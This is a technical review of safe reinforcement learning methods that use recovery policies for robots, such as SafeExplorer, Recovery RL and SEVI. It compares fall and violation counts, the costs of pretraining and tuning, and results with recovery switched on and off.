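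Before the experiment, the researchers trained a recovery policy for each robot, using random starting poses and no reward for walking. They did not update these policies during the experiment, and each one always gave the same action in the same state.

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so data from two alternating policies can bias its updates. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each step by how likely the task policy was to choose the action, divided by how likely the recovery policy was to choose it. But a recovery policy that always gives one action has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer instead leaves recovery steps out of the policy update:

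∇J = E[R × Σ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here J is the expected return with the recovery policy in place, ∇J is the direction in which to change the task policy's parameters to raise J, R is the return of one episode, and π is the task policy. The mask mₜ is 1 when the task policy is in control and 0 when the recovery policy is. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this direction is correct on average. The recovery policy's choices don't depend on the task policy's parameters, so its steps contribute nothing to the derivative. R still includes the rewards collected during recovery, so the task policy can learn how entering states that trigger recovery affects the return.

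SafeExplorer also replaces PPO's learned estimate of future reward during a recovery. If the recovery succeeds after k steps, the value at its start is γᵏ times the value of the state where the task policy resumes. If it fails, the value is only the discounted reward of the final step. Since γ is 0.99, longer recoveries shrink the later value more. The average recovery takes about five steps on HalfCheetah, which reduces that value by 5%, and 159 steps on Ant, which reduces it by about 80%.

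The last addition is an imitation term, which trains the task policy to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

### Falls and rewards on three robots

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO and two published recovery methods. They rebuilt the two recovery methods in the same PPO program, using SafeExplorer's recovery policy and switching rule. They trained each method with ten seeds, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1.

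The Recovery RL port relabels actions as the original does. The other port is based on a method for legged robots that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. It relabels actions in the same way and also subtracts 1 from the reward at each recovery step. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no recovery policy, and the researchers gave them a budget of 0.05 falls per episode.

The table gives mean falls over the whole of training, and the final reward on Ant, where the methods differed most:

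| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL port | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Legged-robot port | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 43 times as often on Ant and 21 times as often on Go1. On HalfCheetah, PPO fell about once every 2,000 steps and SafeExplorer about once every 520,000. These counts exclude falls during the recovery policy's pretraining.

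SafeExplorer also had the highest reward on Ant and Go1. On Go1 it earned 5,509, and the two ports reduced falls only by giving up a lot of reward. On HalfCheetah it earned 3,855, compared with 2,768 for CPO and 2,743 for PPO-Lagrangian. The legged-robot port earned slightly more than SafeExplorer there, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

Constant rescue only partly explains the low count on HalfCheetah. The radius grows to 2.0, but the robot counts as fallen before it is about 1.65 from its upright pose. The recovery policy therefore couldn't act for roughly the last fifth of training, and the task policy had to stay upright by itself.

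On HalfCheetah, the Recovery RL port had a third as many falls as PPO, but its results varied so much between seeds that the size of the reduction is uncertain. On Go1, it had a tenth as many falls as PPO. On Ant, it had 38% more, and neither method learned to walk.

### Why the port fell more often than PPO on Ant

The recovery policy for Ant was weak. Its training reward penalised large control signals, and Daneshmand and colleagues think this kept the policy from pushing hard enough to regain balance. They tested the recovery policies by collecting states in which a trained agent had left the safe region, then starting recovery from each one. On HalfCheetah and Go1, the policy brought the robot back at least 97% of the time. On Ant, it succeeded from 91.3% of the states reached by SafeExplorer, but only 70.4% of those reached by a version without the imitation term.

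The version without imitation also left the safe region about twice as often, 35,150 times compared with 16,366. Together, these figures imply about 10,400 failed recoveries without imitation and 1,400 with it. They come from one training run per version, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it precisely.

The researchers describe a vicious circle in which the task policy keeps getting into danger, the recovery policy keeps failing, and the episodes end before the task policy learns to avoid the danger. In a separate study on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the weakest recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO had without a recovery policy.

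Daneshmand and colleagues also blame biased updates. PPO makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. At a recovery step, the port pairs the action the task policy proposed with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, so PPO changes the probability of an action the robot never took.

Bias may not have been the main cause. The switch depends only on the robot's state, so an unused proposal has no effect on what follows. In any given state, a good unused proposal is as likely as a bad one to precede a good outcome. In a plain policy-gradient step, the misplaced credit and blame should therefore average out, adding noise but not bias. PPO may leave some bias because it limits the size of each update and reuses the same data several times, but probably much less than a consistent push in the wrong direction would.

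The researchers' own tests on Ant point the same way. They started with a version that treats recovery steps as if the task policy had taken them, then added SafeExplorer's parts one at a time:

| Version | Ant reward | Ant falls |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps kept in the update | 1,364 | 4,505 |
| Recovery steps masked out | 222 | 50,011 |
| Masked, with the exact recovery value | 174 | 35,481 |
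| Masked, with the exact value and imitation (SafeExplorer) | 2,698 | 866 |

On Ant, the first version with corrected updates had eleven times as many falls as the uncorrected one, about the same number as the Recovery RL port, so biased updates were probably not the main problem. Performance improved only when the task policy also learned from successful recoveries. The mask still matters, because another version with imitation but no mask averaged 24,584 falls. The port probably failed on Ant because its recovery policy was unreliable and nothing taught the task policy to regain balance.

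### Why constrained methods did as well on HalfCheetah

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have no recovery policy, had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah. They averaged 17 and 9 falls per run, far fewer than their budget allowed. A run of 8 million steps contains about 8,000 full-length episodes, so a budget of 0.05 falls per episode would permit around 400 falls.

The HalfCheetah robot is easy to keep upright. It moves only in a vertical plane, so it can't topple sideways, and it counts as fallen only if it pitches by about 90 degrees or moves too far up or down. A cost of 1 per fall was enough to teach both methods to avoid falling. They earned about 28% less reward than SafeExplorer, probably because they ran more cautiously. They also benefited from automatic rescaling of observations and rewards, which SafeExplorer didn't use.

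CPO also had about as many falls as SafeExplorer on Ant (838 against 866), but it earned less than half the reward. A designer who cared only about falls would have no reason to prefer SafeExplorer on either robot. Under Safety Gym's dominance rule, SafeExplorer would rank above CPO on HalfCheetah, where it earned more reward and had slightly fewer falls, but not on Ant, where CPO had slightly fewer falls.

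The constrained methods failed on Go1. CPO ended with an average of 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its budget. It fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO and earned a tenth as much reward. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that constrained methods penalise a fall only after it has happened, whereas a recovery policy can act before it. This fits the results on Go1, where even the Recovery RL port had far fewer falls than either constrained method. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, both constrained methods had far fewer falls than the port, so having a recovery policy did not always work better than learning from past falls.

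### What the port leaves out

The port shares only part of its design with the method that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested:

| | Original Recovery RL | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning | Off-policy (SAC) | On-policy (PPO) |
| When recovery starts | When a learned critic scores the proposed action as too risky | When the robot is too far from its upright pose |
| Recovery policy during the task | Keeps learning | Stays fixed |
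| Safety critic pretrained on recorded violations | Yes | No safety critic |
| Relabelling of actions | Yes | Yes |

Daneshmand and colleagues made these changes so they could compare ways of handling the data from recovery steps while keeping everything else the same. Running the original with SAC would have changed the learning algorithm, the use of stored experience and the size of the networks. The port suits their question, but a poor result from it doesn't show that the original would also have failed.

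The port's lack of a safety critic may matter most on Ant. The original critic takes the recovery policy into account, so if recoveries often failed from a certain posture, it should learn to give higher scores to actions leading there, and the switch to recovery would come earlier. The port can't make this adjustment because its radius follows a fixed schedule. The original recovery policy could also improve with practice, although the robot might fall many times first.

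The schedule, which phases out the recovery policy, could also put the port at a disadvantage on HalfCheetah. It suits SafeExplorer, which trains its task policy to recover on its own. The port has no such training, but it also loses its recovery policy in the last fifth of the run. The original has no such schedule.

The learning algorithms differ too. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, so they often need fewer steps to learn a task, and a shorter run leaves less time to fall. But the original's learned critic can also miss dangers that a simple measure of tilt would catch. The port shows that relabelling works poorly with PPO and a weak, fixed recovery policy, but it is much weaker evidence about Recovery RL with its own critic and learning algorithm.

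### Recovery RL on Safety Gym tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared their dead-ends method with a version of Recovery RL much closer to the original. This version has a pretrained safety critic, relabels actions and uses SAC for the task policy. They also tested SAC without a safety layer and the constrained method WCSAC. They used five navigation tasks built on Safety Gym and ended each episode at its first violation.

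Each cell in the table shows the number of violations during training, followed by the final policy's average return in brackets:

| Task | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | Dead-ends method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 (2.8) | 1,453 (2.9) | 311 (2.8) | 119 (2.9) |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 (17.4) | 1,451 (19.0) | 92 (7.5) | 86 (20.8) |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 (12.6) | 5,739 (7.8) | 408 (1.2) | 236 (14.1) |
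| CarGoal1 | 14,850 (16.7) | 6,199 (18.7) | 1,006 (1.8) | 786 (15.4) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 (17.0) | 10,825 (1.1) | 546 (7.0) | 706 (7.0) |

In another group's tests, Recovery RL had 5 to 58 times fewer training violations than SAC and 5 to 20 times fewer than WCSAC. This is the best outside support for the main claim about recovery methods, because all three methods were baselines in the study and the researchers had no reason to exaggerate Recovery RL's lead.

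On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, Recovery RL's return was only about a tenth of SAC's, so it may have avoided violations partly by making little progress. StaticEnv provides better evidence for Recovery RL, because it matched SAC's return there with a fifth as many violations. On DoggoGoal1, it had a higher return and fewer violations than WCSAC.

The two methods also differed in pretraining. Recovery RL learned about danger from stored data before the task began, whereas WCSAC had to learn about it by committing violations. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a recovery policy from the benefit of prior data. Thananjeyan and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by giving most of the competing methods the same pretrained critic.

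Zhang and colleagues attribute the low returns to excessive intervention. To show this, they took a task policy that SAC had trained without a safety layer and added each method's pretrained critic and recovery policy. Recovery RL's safety layer took control in 42% to 99% of steps, depending on the task, compared with 1% to 78% for their own. On CarGoal1, the SAC policy's return fell from 16.7 to 0.1 with Recovery RL's layer and to 8.2 with their own.

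They attribute the difference to the critics. A critic rates many recoverable situations as dangerous if its estimates are based on an untrained task policy staying in control, whereas theirs is meant to block only unrecoverable ones. They prove that, with ideal critics and the same threshold, their rule allows every policy that the stricter rule allows, and possibly more.

However, their description of Recovery RL differs slightly from the original design. They say its critic evaluates only the task policy, but the original critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together. If they implemented the critic as they describe it, their version was more cautious than the original, which would lower its return and could also give it fewer violations than the original would have had.

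### The comparison in *RECREG*

*RECREG* (October 2026) includes Recovery RL among its baselines on tasks with a small number of states and actions. In one, Bridge Crossing, an agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid without touching lava, and 4% of its moves are replaced with random ones. The paper plots return and the probability of staying safe, averaged over ten seeds and the last 100 training episodes. It doesn't plot a running total of violations, so the comparison shows safety near the end of training but not how many violations the agents committed before then.

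According to the paper, the baselines as a group met the safety target less reliably, and those that did meet it often earned less reward. The paper also describes Recovery RL as too conservative, for much the same reason that Zhang and colleagues gave.

The settings may have made Recovery RL more conservative than it needed to be. Bridge Crossing allows a total risk of 5% over an episode of up to 400 steps. For Recovery RL, the researchers divided this evenly across the steps to get a risk threshold of 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125. But Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of later violations as well as one on the next step, so they were comparing a long-term risk with a one-step allowance. An agent standing next to lava has around a 1% chance of slipping into it on the next move, about 80 times the threshold. Recovery RL would have to hand over control well before the agent got that close.

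*RECREG* says that splitting the risk evenly is typically too conservative, and it describes a more flexible budget for its own method. The original Recovery RL experiments used thresholds of 0.05 to 0.35 on most tasks. Those values would be too loose for a 5% limit on total risk, but a wide range of thresholds lies between them and 0.000125.

The paper's larger experiments, which use image observations, don't include Recovery RL as a baseline. They compare the new method, which also has a recovery policy, with an augmented Lagrangian method, using five seeds. Both methods build on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment.

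| Task | Lagrangian: return | Lagrangian: violation rate | *RECREG*: return | *RECREG*: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 19.1 | 0.0111 | 17.3 | 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | 12.7 | 0.0337 | 7.9 | 0.0213 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.2 | 0.0444 | 7.6 | 0.0037 |

The recovery method had a lower violation rate and a lower return than the Lagrangian agent on all three tasks. A user who can tolerate some violations might prefer the Lagrangian agent. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, the trade-off reversed when the rule was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The Lagrangian agent had a slightly lower violation rate but scored 580 points, compared with 2,700 for the recovery method.

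### A comparison that includes a real robot arm

In their October 2026 paper, Shithil and Liu compared their method, SEVI, with recovery-based learning on two simulated manipulation tasks and on the USB insertion task with a real Franka arm. SEVI switches to the recovery policy when the predicted risk is high or when the critic has seen too little similar data to predict risk reliably. It had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based learning, which usually relies on predicted risk alone. That range doesn't measure how much a recovery policy helps compared with having no safety layer.

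SEVI's lead is consistent with the 2020 surgical robot results, where every collision occurred while the critic rated the task policy's action as safe enough. A critic that also estimated its own uncertainty might have prevented some of those collisions.

Unlike the original, SEVI also trains its task policy on the actions the robot actually took, without relabelling, yet it had the highest final success rate of the methods tested. In the 2020 experiment, the agent rarely completed Object Extraction without relabelling. SEVI may succeed without it because its task policy also learns from demonstrations, which show it what to do even when its own proposed actions are often overruled. How much relabelling matters therefore probably depends on the rest of the training method.

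### Tests by rival authors

Researchers who propose a new method tend to choose tests that expose the weakness it fixes. Daneshmand and colleagues deliberately kept their weak Ant recovery policy to study what happens when recovery is unreliable. This is reasonable, since controllers on real robots will also be imperfect, but it creates the conditions in which SafeExplorer's imitation term helps most. Zhang and colleagues argue that Recovery RL intervenes too much, and their tests reward agents for exploring freely.

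The same incentives make some favourable results more convincing. Recovery RL had fewer training violations than an unprotected agent on all five of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Its port, which lacked the original's safety critic, averaged fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah and Go1 but more on Ant. The evidence that recovery methods also match other methods on reward is weaker, since Recovery RL earned much less than WCSAC on three of the five Safety Gym tasks.

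The groups that built the main benchmarks have no recovery method to promote, so they could run a more neutral test, but their published comparisons don't include recovery methods.

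## Which violations does the count leave out?

The training counts compared so far run from the start of the agent's task to the end of training. An agent using a recovery method learns much of what it knows about danger before the task begins, partly from real violations that these counts omit. The counts also omit violations that happen while researchers tune settings and test the final policy.

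### Violations recorded before training

Thananjeyan and colleagues list how many of the recorded steps, or transitions, in each pretraining set contain a violation:

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
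| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Image Obstacle Avoidance (physical) | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

One incident can produce many violating transitions. If recording continues after a robot hits a wall, every further step against the wall adds another. In SEVI, Shithil and Liu label every step after the first failure as unsafe when they train the safety critic, but they count the whole stretch as one unsafe event. The 455 violating transitions in Navigation 1 could therefore come from 455 separate collisions, about one every 18 steps, or from far fewer. This distinction matters most for the physical task, where the recordings show a real surgical robot touching obstacles.

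Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data means violating constraints. They reply that a person can supervise the recording, or a simple hand-written controller can produce it, so the robot has fewer uncontrolled accidents later. This is convincing where a person can make the contact gentle, but less so for a dropped object, which breaks just as easily under supervision. They also argue that the data doesn't have to come from the task the agent will learn, so a robot could reuse recordings of violations from earlier jobs in the same environment. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers made new recordings for each task with a hand-written controller.

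Recovery RL still did well on Object Extraction with a smaller dataset of 1,000 recorded transitions. At the same 1.8% share, about 18 of those would be violations.

Four of the competing methods (LR, SQRL, RSPO and RCPO) received the same recordings, so counting the recorded violations adds the same number to each method's total. The differences between the totals stay the same, but the success-to-violation ratios move much closer together. Suppose two methods each have 500 successes, one with 10 violations and the other with 50. Their scores are 45.5 and 9.8, so the first looks 4.6 times as efficient. Adding 363 recorded violations to both changes the scores to 1.34 and 1.21, so the first looks only 1.1 times as efficient.

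The unconstrained agent and the reward-penalty method (RP) didn't use the recordings, so in this comparison the recorded violations count only against Recovery RL. If each violating transition in the Object Extraction recordings were a separate incident, Recovery RL would need more than 363 fewer violations than RP during a single training run to have a lower total.

### Recorded failures on a real robot

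Later methods have kept the offline phase. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which builds on the idea of Recovery RL, uses demonstrations of failures and recoveries before a robot starts improving its policy online.

Shithil and Liu report an average of 15 unsafe events per three-hour session for SEVI on USB insertion, or about 45 over three sessions. Before those sessions, they used 50 failed attempts to set the thresholds for switching to the recovery policy. They also trained the critic on failure demonstrations and the recovery policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the robot away from a near-failure.

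SEVI can still prevent more failures than its preparation causes. Training without a safety layer averaged 56 unsafe events per session, about 41 more than with SEVI, so the number prevented exceeded the 50 calibration failures during the second session. Offsetting the failures used to train the critic would take longer. Shithil and Liu recorded another 250 failures to study how the critic's uncertainty changes with more data, but someone who only wanted to use the method wouldn't have to repeat them.

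Learning about danger from safe data would avoid many of these violations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from datasets with few or no violations. They use a language model to turn written descriptions of unsafe states into a cost function, and a learned model of the environment to predict which safe-looking states lead to unsafe ones. Their method reduced violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it trains a policy entirely from stored data, so it is unclear how well the idea would work for a recovery policy that has to rescue an exploring agent.

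### Falls while training the recovery policy

SafeExplorer needs no recorded violations, but the robot falls while the recovery policy learns to keep it upright. Daneshmand and colleagues counted 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1 while pretraining this policy. On Ant, the robot fell about once every 113 steps, nearly twice as often as it did while learning to walk with PPO. Frequent falls are to be expected because the pretraining episodes start from random and often precarious poses.

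The main results leave these falls out. To include them, let F be PPO's falls per run, S SafeExplorer's falls per run, P the pretraining falls, and n the number of training runs that share one recovery policy:

reduction = F / (S + P/n)

For a single run on Ant, this gives 37,600 / (866 + 17,723) ≈ 2.0. The table applies the formula to all three robots:

| Robot | One run | Ten runs | Forty runs | Pretraining ignored |
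|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 121 | 200 | 255 |
| Ant | 2.0 | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Go1 | 2.8 | 13 | 18 | 21 |

Daneshmand and colleagues give the figures for forty runs because forty of the runs in their study used the recovery policy. Most of those runs repeated the same task for research purposes, and a company that trains one walking policy would be closer to the first column. But the recovery policy learns only to stand and stabilise, so the same robot could reuse it when learning to walk, turn or climb.

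Even the single-run figures leave out some falls, because pretraining continued after the researchers saved the recovery policy they used. Including those falls lowers the reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6. The HalfCheetah figure is less certain than the others because an older version of the training program ended its pretraining episodes under a different rule, which the researchers no longer have.

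CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need no recovery pretraining, so counting the falls during pretraining also changes SafeExplorer's comparison with them. When a single run includes all of those falls, SafeExplorer's total rises to 183 on HalfCheetah, against 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant it rises to 18,589, against 838 for CPO and 3,586 for PPO-Lagrangian. Even if the pretraining were reused across runs, SafeExplorer would not have fewer falls than PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah or CPO on Ant, because it had slightly more before pretraining was counted. On Go1, SafeExplorer still has the fewest falls, with 6,299 against 12,859 for PPO-Lagrangian and 37,364 for CPO.

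Daneshmand and colleagues argue that pretraining moves falls into a simulator or a controlled rig, where they do little damage. This is a good reason to give a pretraining fall less weight than a fall during the task. But if developers have a simulator accurate enough to train the recovery policy, they can also use it to pretrain the task policy. A fair comparison would then start PPO from a policy trained in the same simulator.

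### Violations during the search for settings

Researchers usually try several settings before a published run, and each trial is a training run with its own violations. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a typical search, over three learning rates for each method and then over cost budgets and other safety settings. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the risk discount and risk threshold for Recovery RL, then the penalty weights for most of its competitors. Their main training curves show only the best settings they found.

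Daneshmand and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate the cost of one such search. They tried five weights for SafeExplorer's imitation term, with ten seeds each, and chose the weight with the fewest falls on HalfCheetah:

| Weight | HalfCheetah falls per run | Ant falls per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 2,412 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 33 | 423 |
| 0.01 | 142 | 531 |
| 0.1 | 112 | 168 |
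| 1 | 236 | 7,738 |
| One run at each weight | 723 | 11,272 |

The agent fell about 7,200 times on HalfCheetah during the whole search over weights, compared with 153 times in total across the ten runs behind the headline result. If a developer tried each weight only once and kept the best policy, the expected total, including pretraining, would be 891 falls on HalfCheetah and 28,995 on Ant. The reductions against PPO would then be by factors of only 4.4 and 1.3.

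That estimate assumes PPO needs no search for settings. The researchers didn't need one in this study because they used standard settings from a public code library, which other people had already found by searching. SafeExplorer's weight could become a standard setting in the same way, and the researchers already used it on Go1 without a new search.

Most of the falls come from bad settings. On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer averaged 15 falls when the safe region grew gradually, but between 1,400 and 5,038 when the researchers kept it at a fixed size. A single trial with bad settings can therefore cause more falls than many runs with good ones.

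Choosing a recovery policy also involves a search, and Daneshmand and colleagues suggest first testing how often each candidate returns the robot to safety from 200 states in which it is about to fall. On Walker2D, the candidates they tested succeeded 97%, 72% and 58% of the time, which implies about 146 falls in total for one round of tests. The two weaker candidates led to about three times as many falls as PPO, or more than 75,000 extra falls in an average run, so the test can prevent far more falls than it causes.

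Shithil and Liu compared candidate thresholds on the same recordings of 50 successes and 50 failures, so trying more thresholds didn't require more failures. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024), whose experiments include a real robot arm that pours coffee, instead adjusts its safety settings automatically during training, so the ordinary training count includes any violations caused by poor early settings.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method and calls for researchers to report the settings they searched and the number of trials. For safe learning, the report should also include the number of violations in those trials.

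### Interventions have costs too

A successful recovery adds nothing to the violation count, but it still uses time and may strain the robot. In SafeExplorer, the recovery policy controlled an average of 7.8% of training steps on HalfCheetah, 27.6% on Ant and an estimated 12.9% on Go1. The Ant run represents about 111 hours of robot time, so the recovery policy would control the robot for about 31 hours.

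A robot with more interventions may have shorter ones. In one logged run per robot, the recovery policy intervened 80,546 times on HalfCheetah and 16,366 times on Ant, but recoveries lasted an average of a quarter of a second on HalfCheetah and eight seconds on Ant. Thousands of short corrections might wear out a motor, while long recoveries mainly delay learning. If a human intervenes instead, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest for tasks where recovery is hard to learn, each intervention also takes up that person's attention.

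Some interventions start after something has gone wrong. In one of the recovery behaviours that Shithil and Liu tested, the robot backs away after unintended contact. Their definition of an unsafe event covers excessive force and entry into forbidden areas, so a light bump followed by a recovery might not count. Leaving out light bumps is reasonable if they are harmless, but a thousand of them could still damage a connector.

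Shithil and Liu report the intervention rate and the time per attempt alongside unsafe events. After 175 minutes of training in one representative run, SEVI took 7.6 seconds per attempt, and the recovery method with a standard critic took 11.4. SEVI was also safer, but the violation count alone would not show that it was faster.

### Testing the final policy with recovery on and off

Training logs record the combined behavior of the task policy and the recovery policy. A low violation count could mean that the task policy has learned to stay safe, or that the recovery policy keeps intervening to prevent violations. Running some test episodes with recovery switched off distinguishes the two cases.

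Daneshmand and colleagues ran this test in a separate set of ten SafeExplorer runs per robot. The figures are averages over the last fifth of training:

| Robot | Reward with recovery on | Reward with recovery off | Falls per episode with recovery off |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

The HalfCheetah policy no longer needed recovery. Without recovery, the Ant policy's reward was unaffected, but the robot still fell in about one episode in eight. The Go1 policy still partly depended on recovery, which controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training, and its reward dropped 11% without recovery.

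With recovery off, SafeExplorer fell about as often per episode on Ant and Go1 as the safer of the two constrained methods did at the end of training. On Ant, the safer method was CPO, with 0.10 falls per episode to PPO-Lagrangian's 0.33. On Go1, it was PPO-Lagrangian, with 0.38 to CPO's 0.96. SafeExplorer earned about two and a half times CPO's reward on Ant, but without recovery its policy there was no safer than CPO's.

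A second test compared SafeExplorer with PPO, using policies trained with somewhat different safe regions. With recovery off, SafeExplorer had 90 falls on Ant and PPO had 939. The gap was much smaller on Go1, where SafeExplorer had 912 falls and PPO had 1,113. SafeExplorer's large advantage over PPO during training on Go1 therefore came mostly from the recovery policy, and only a little of it carried over to the task policy.

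Dependence on the recovery policy was clearest in Walker2D. The best SafeExplorer configuration there earned a reward of 636 with recovery on and 260 with it off, while PPO earned about 860 in the same test. Anyone who removed the recovery policy after training would have earned more reward with PPO's policy.

Whether this matters depends on what the robot will run after training. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports that choice for safety filters, which check each proposed action and override unsafe ones. It proves that a policy trained and used with the same ideal filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter, and its policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.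 In both cases, the relevant result is the one measured with the filter on.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) instead trains policies that can run without a filter, and checks each one over 100 unfiltered episodes. Testing these policies with the filter on would reveal little about how they behave without it. Papers on recovery methods should report results with recovery both on and off, because a recovery policy that stays on can still fail if a sensor breaks or the situation is unfamiliar. The result with recovery off indicates how much would then go wrong.

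Daneshmand and colleagues ran about five test episodes with recovery off after every fourth policy update, or around 1,200 unprotected episodes in a run of 8 million steps. Falls in these episodes are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each would be as damaging as a fall in training, so developers would need to run far fewer of these episodes and count the falls.

### A complete ledger

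Researchers already do this kind of accounting for data. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) charges a method that learns from stored training histories for the steps needed to collect them, which brings its total to about 4 million, compared with 1 million for the paper's own method. A ledger for violations would work in the same way. The last column fills it in for SafeExplorer on Ant:

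| Stage | What to record | SafeExplorer on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Separate incidents, and how they were produced | None used |
| Recovery pretraining | All violations, including those after the saved version | 21,425 falls |
| Search for settings | Violations in every trial run | About 11,300 falls with one run per weight |
| Task training | All violations, whichever policy was in control | 866 falls |
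| Interventions | Number, length and any damage or human help | 16,366 in one run, about 8 seconds each |
| Final tests | Violations with recovery on and off, and the number of test episodes | 0.12 falls per episode with recovery off |

The first three stages can serve several training runs. The violations they add per run depend on how many runs share them, so the ledger should include the number of runs. It should also separate violations in simulation, under supervision and during unsupervised learning. If a developer pretrains and tunes in a simulator, only the 866 falls in task training would happen on the robot. A developer who does everything on hardware would have to repair the robot after more than 33,000 falls.

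## Do the gains survive fair tuning?

Tuning can also decide which method wins a comparison. Before training, researchers fix each method's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the risk threshold or a penalty weight. A method may win because they spent longer searching for good values for it than for its rivals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines fair tuning as giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which can mean different settings for different algorithms.

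### How the 2020 experiment chose its settings

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method on each task and kept the settings with the highest success-to-violation ratio, which was also the score they reported. They first chose the safety critic's discount γ and the risk threshold for Recovery RL. They then used the same two values for the other methods that use a safety critic, and searched for the best penalty weight λ for LR (the Lagrangian baseline), RCPO (which subtracts the critic's score from the reward) and RP (which subtracts a fixed amount for each violation).

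Each pair in the table is γ followed by the risk threshold:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery | Rivals' critic | LR's λ | RCPO's λ | RP's λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Maze | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.15 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
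| Object Extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Image Maze | 0.65, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Physical robot | 0.55, 0.05 | not run | 0.55, 0.05 | 1,000 | not run | not run |

LR's penalty weights range from 10 to 5,000, but much of this spread comes from the units of the reward. In Navigation 1, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, about −50 at the start. In Object Extraction, it is −1 until the robot lifts the block. So RP's penalty of 1,000 in Navigation 1 equals 20 steps of reward at the starting distance, while its penalty of 50 in Object Extraction equals 50 steps. Recovery RL has a practical advantage on new tasks because its threshold, which limits a discounted probability, doesn't depend on reward units and ranged only from 0.05 to 0.35.

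LR adjusts λ during training, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that LR's performance still depended strongly on λ's starting value. This suggests that λ often didn't reach a suitable level soon enough. Adjusting λ faster might have helped, but they don't report a search over adjustment speeds.

Two of the rivals had no search of their own for the penalty weight λ. SQRL used the λ chosen for LR, and RSPO started at twice LR's best λ and lowered it steadily to zero. This matters most for SQRL, the closest rival to Recovery RL. It also used critic settings chosen for Recovery RL.

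Recovery RL also had some extra freedom because the researchers tested two versions of it on most tasks, and the model-based version's planning horizon varied from 5 to 15 steps between tasks. However, they describe γ and the threshold as the only settings they tuned. They don't state how many values they tried for any method, so a reader can't tell whether they tried the same number for each.

### Should the rivals have had their own critic settings?

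Thananjeyan and colleagues' shared settings are a sensible way to isolate how each method uses the critic. If LR had used a different discount from Recovery RL, a difference in violations could have come from the critic's scores instead of from the choice between penalising risk and switching policies.

Someone choosing a method for a robot has a different question, because they would tune the critic for whichever method they used. In the table, the two versions of Recovery RL have different critic settings on three of the six simulated tasks. If two recovery policies need different critics, a penalty method may well need a different one again.

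The clearest case is Object Extraction, where the rival methods used the model-free version's settings but the model-based version performed best. With an accurate critic, the model-based version's settings flag an inevitable violation two steps earlier than the rivals' settings. An earlier warning might have helped the rivals too.

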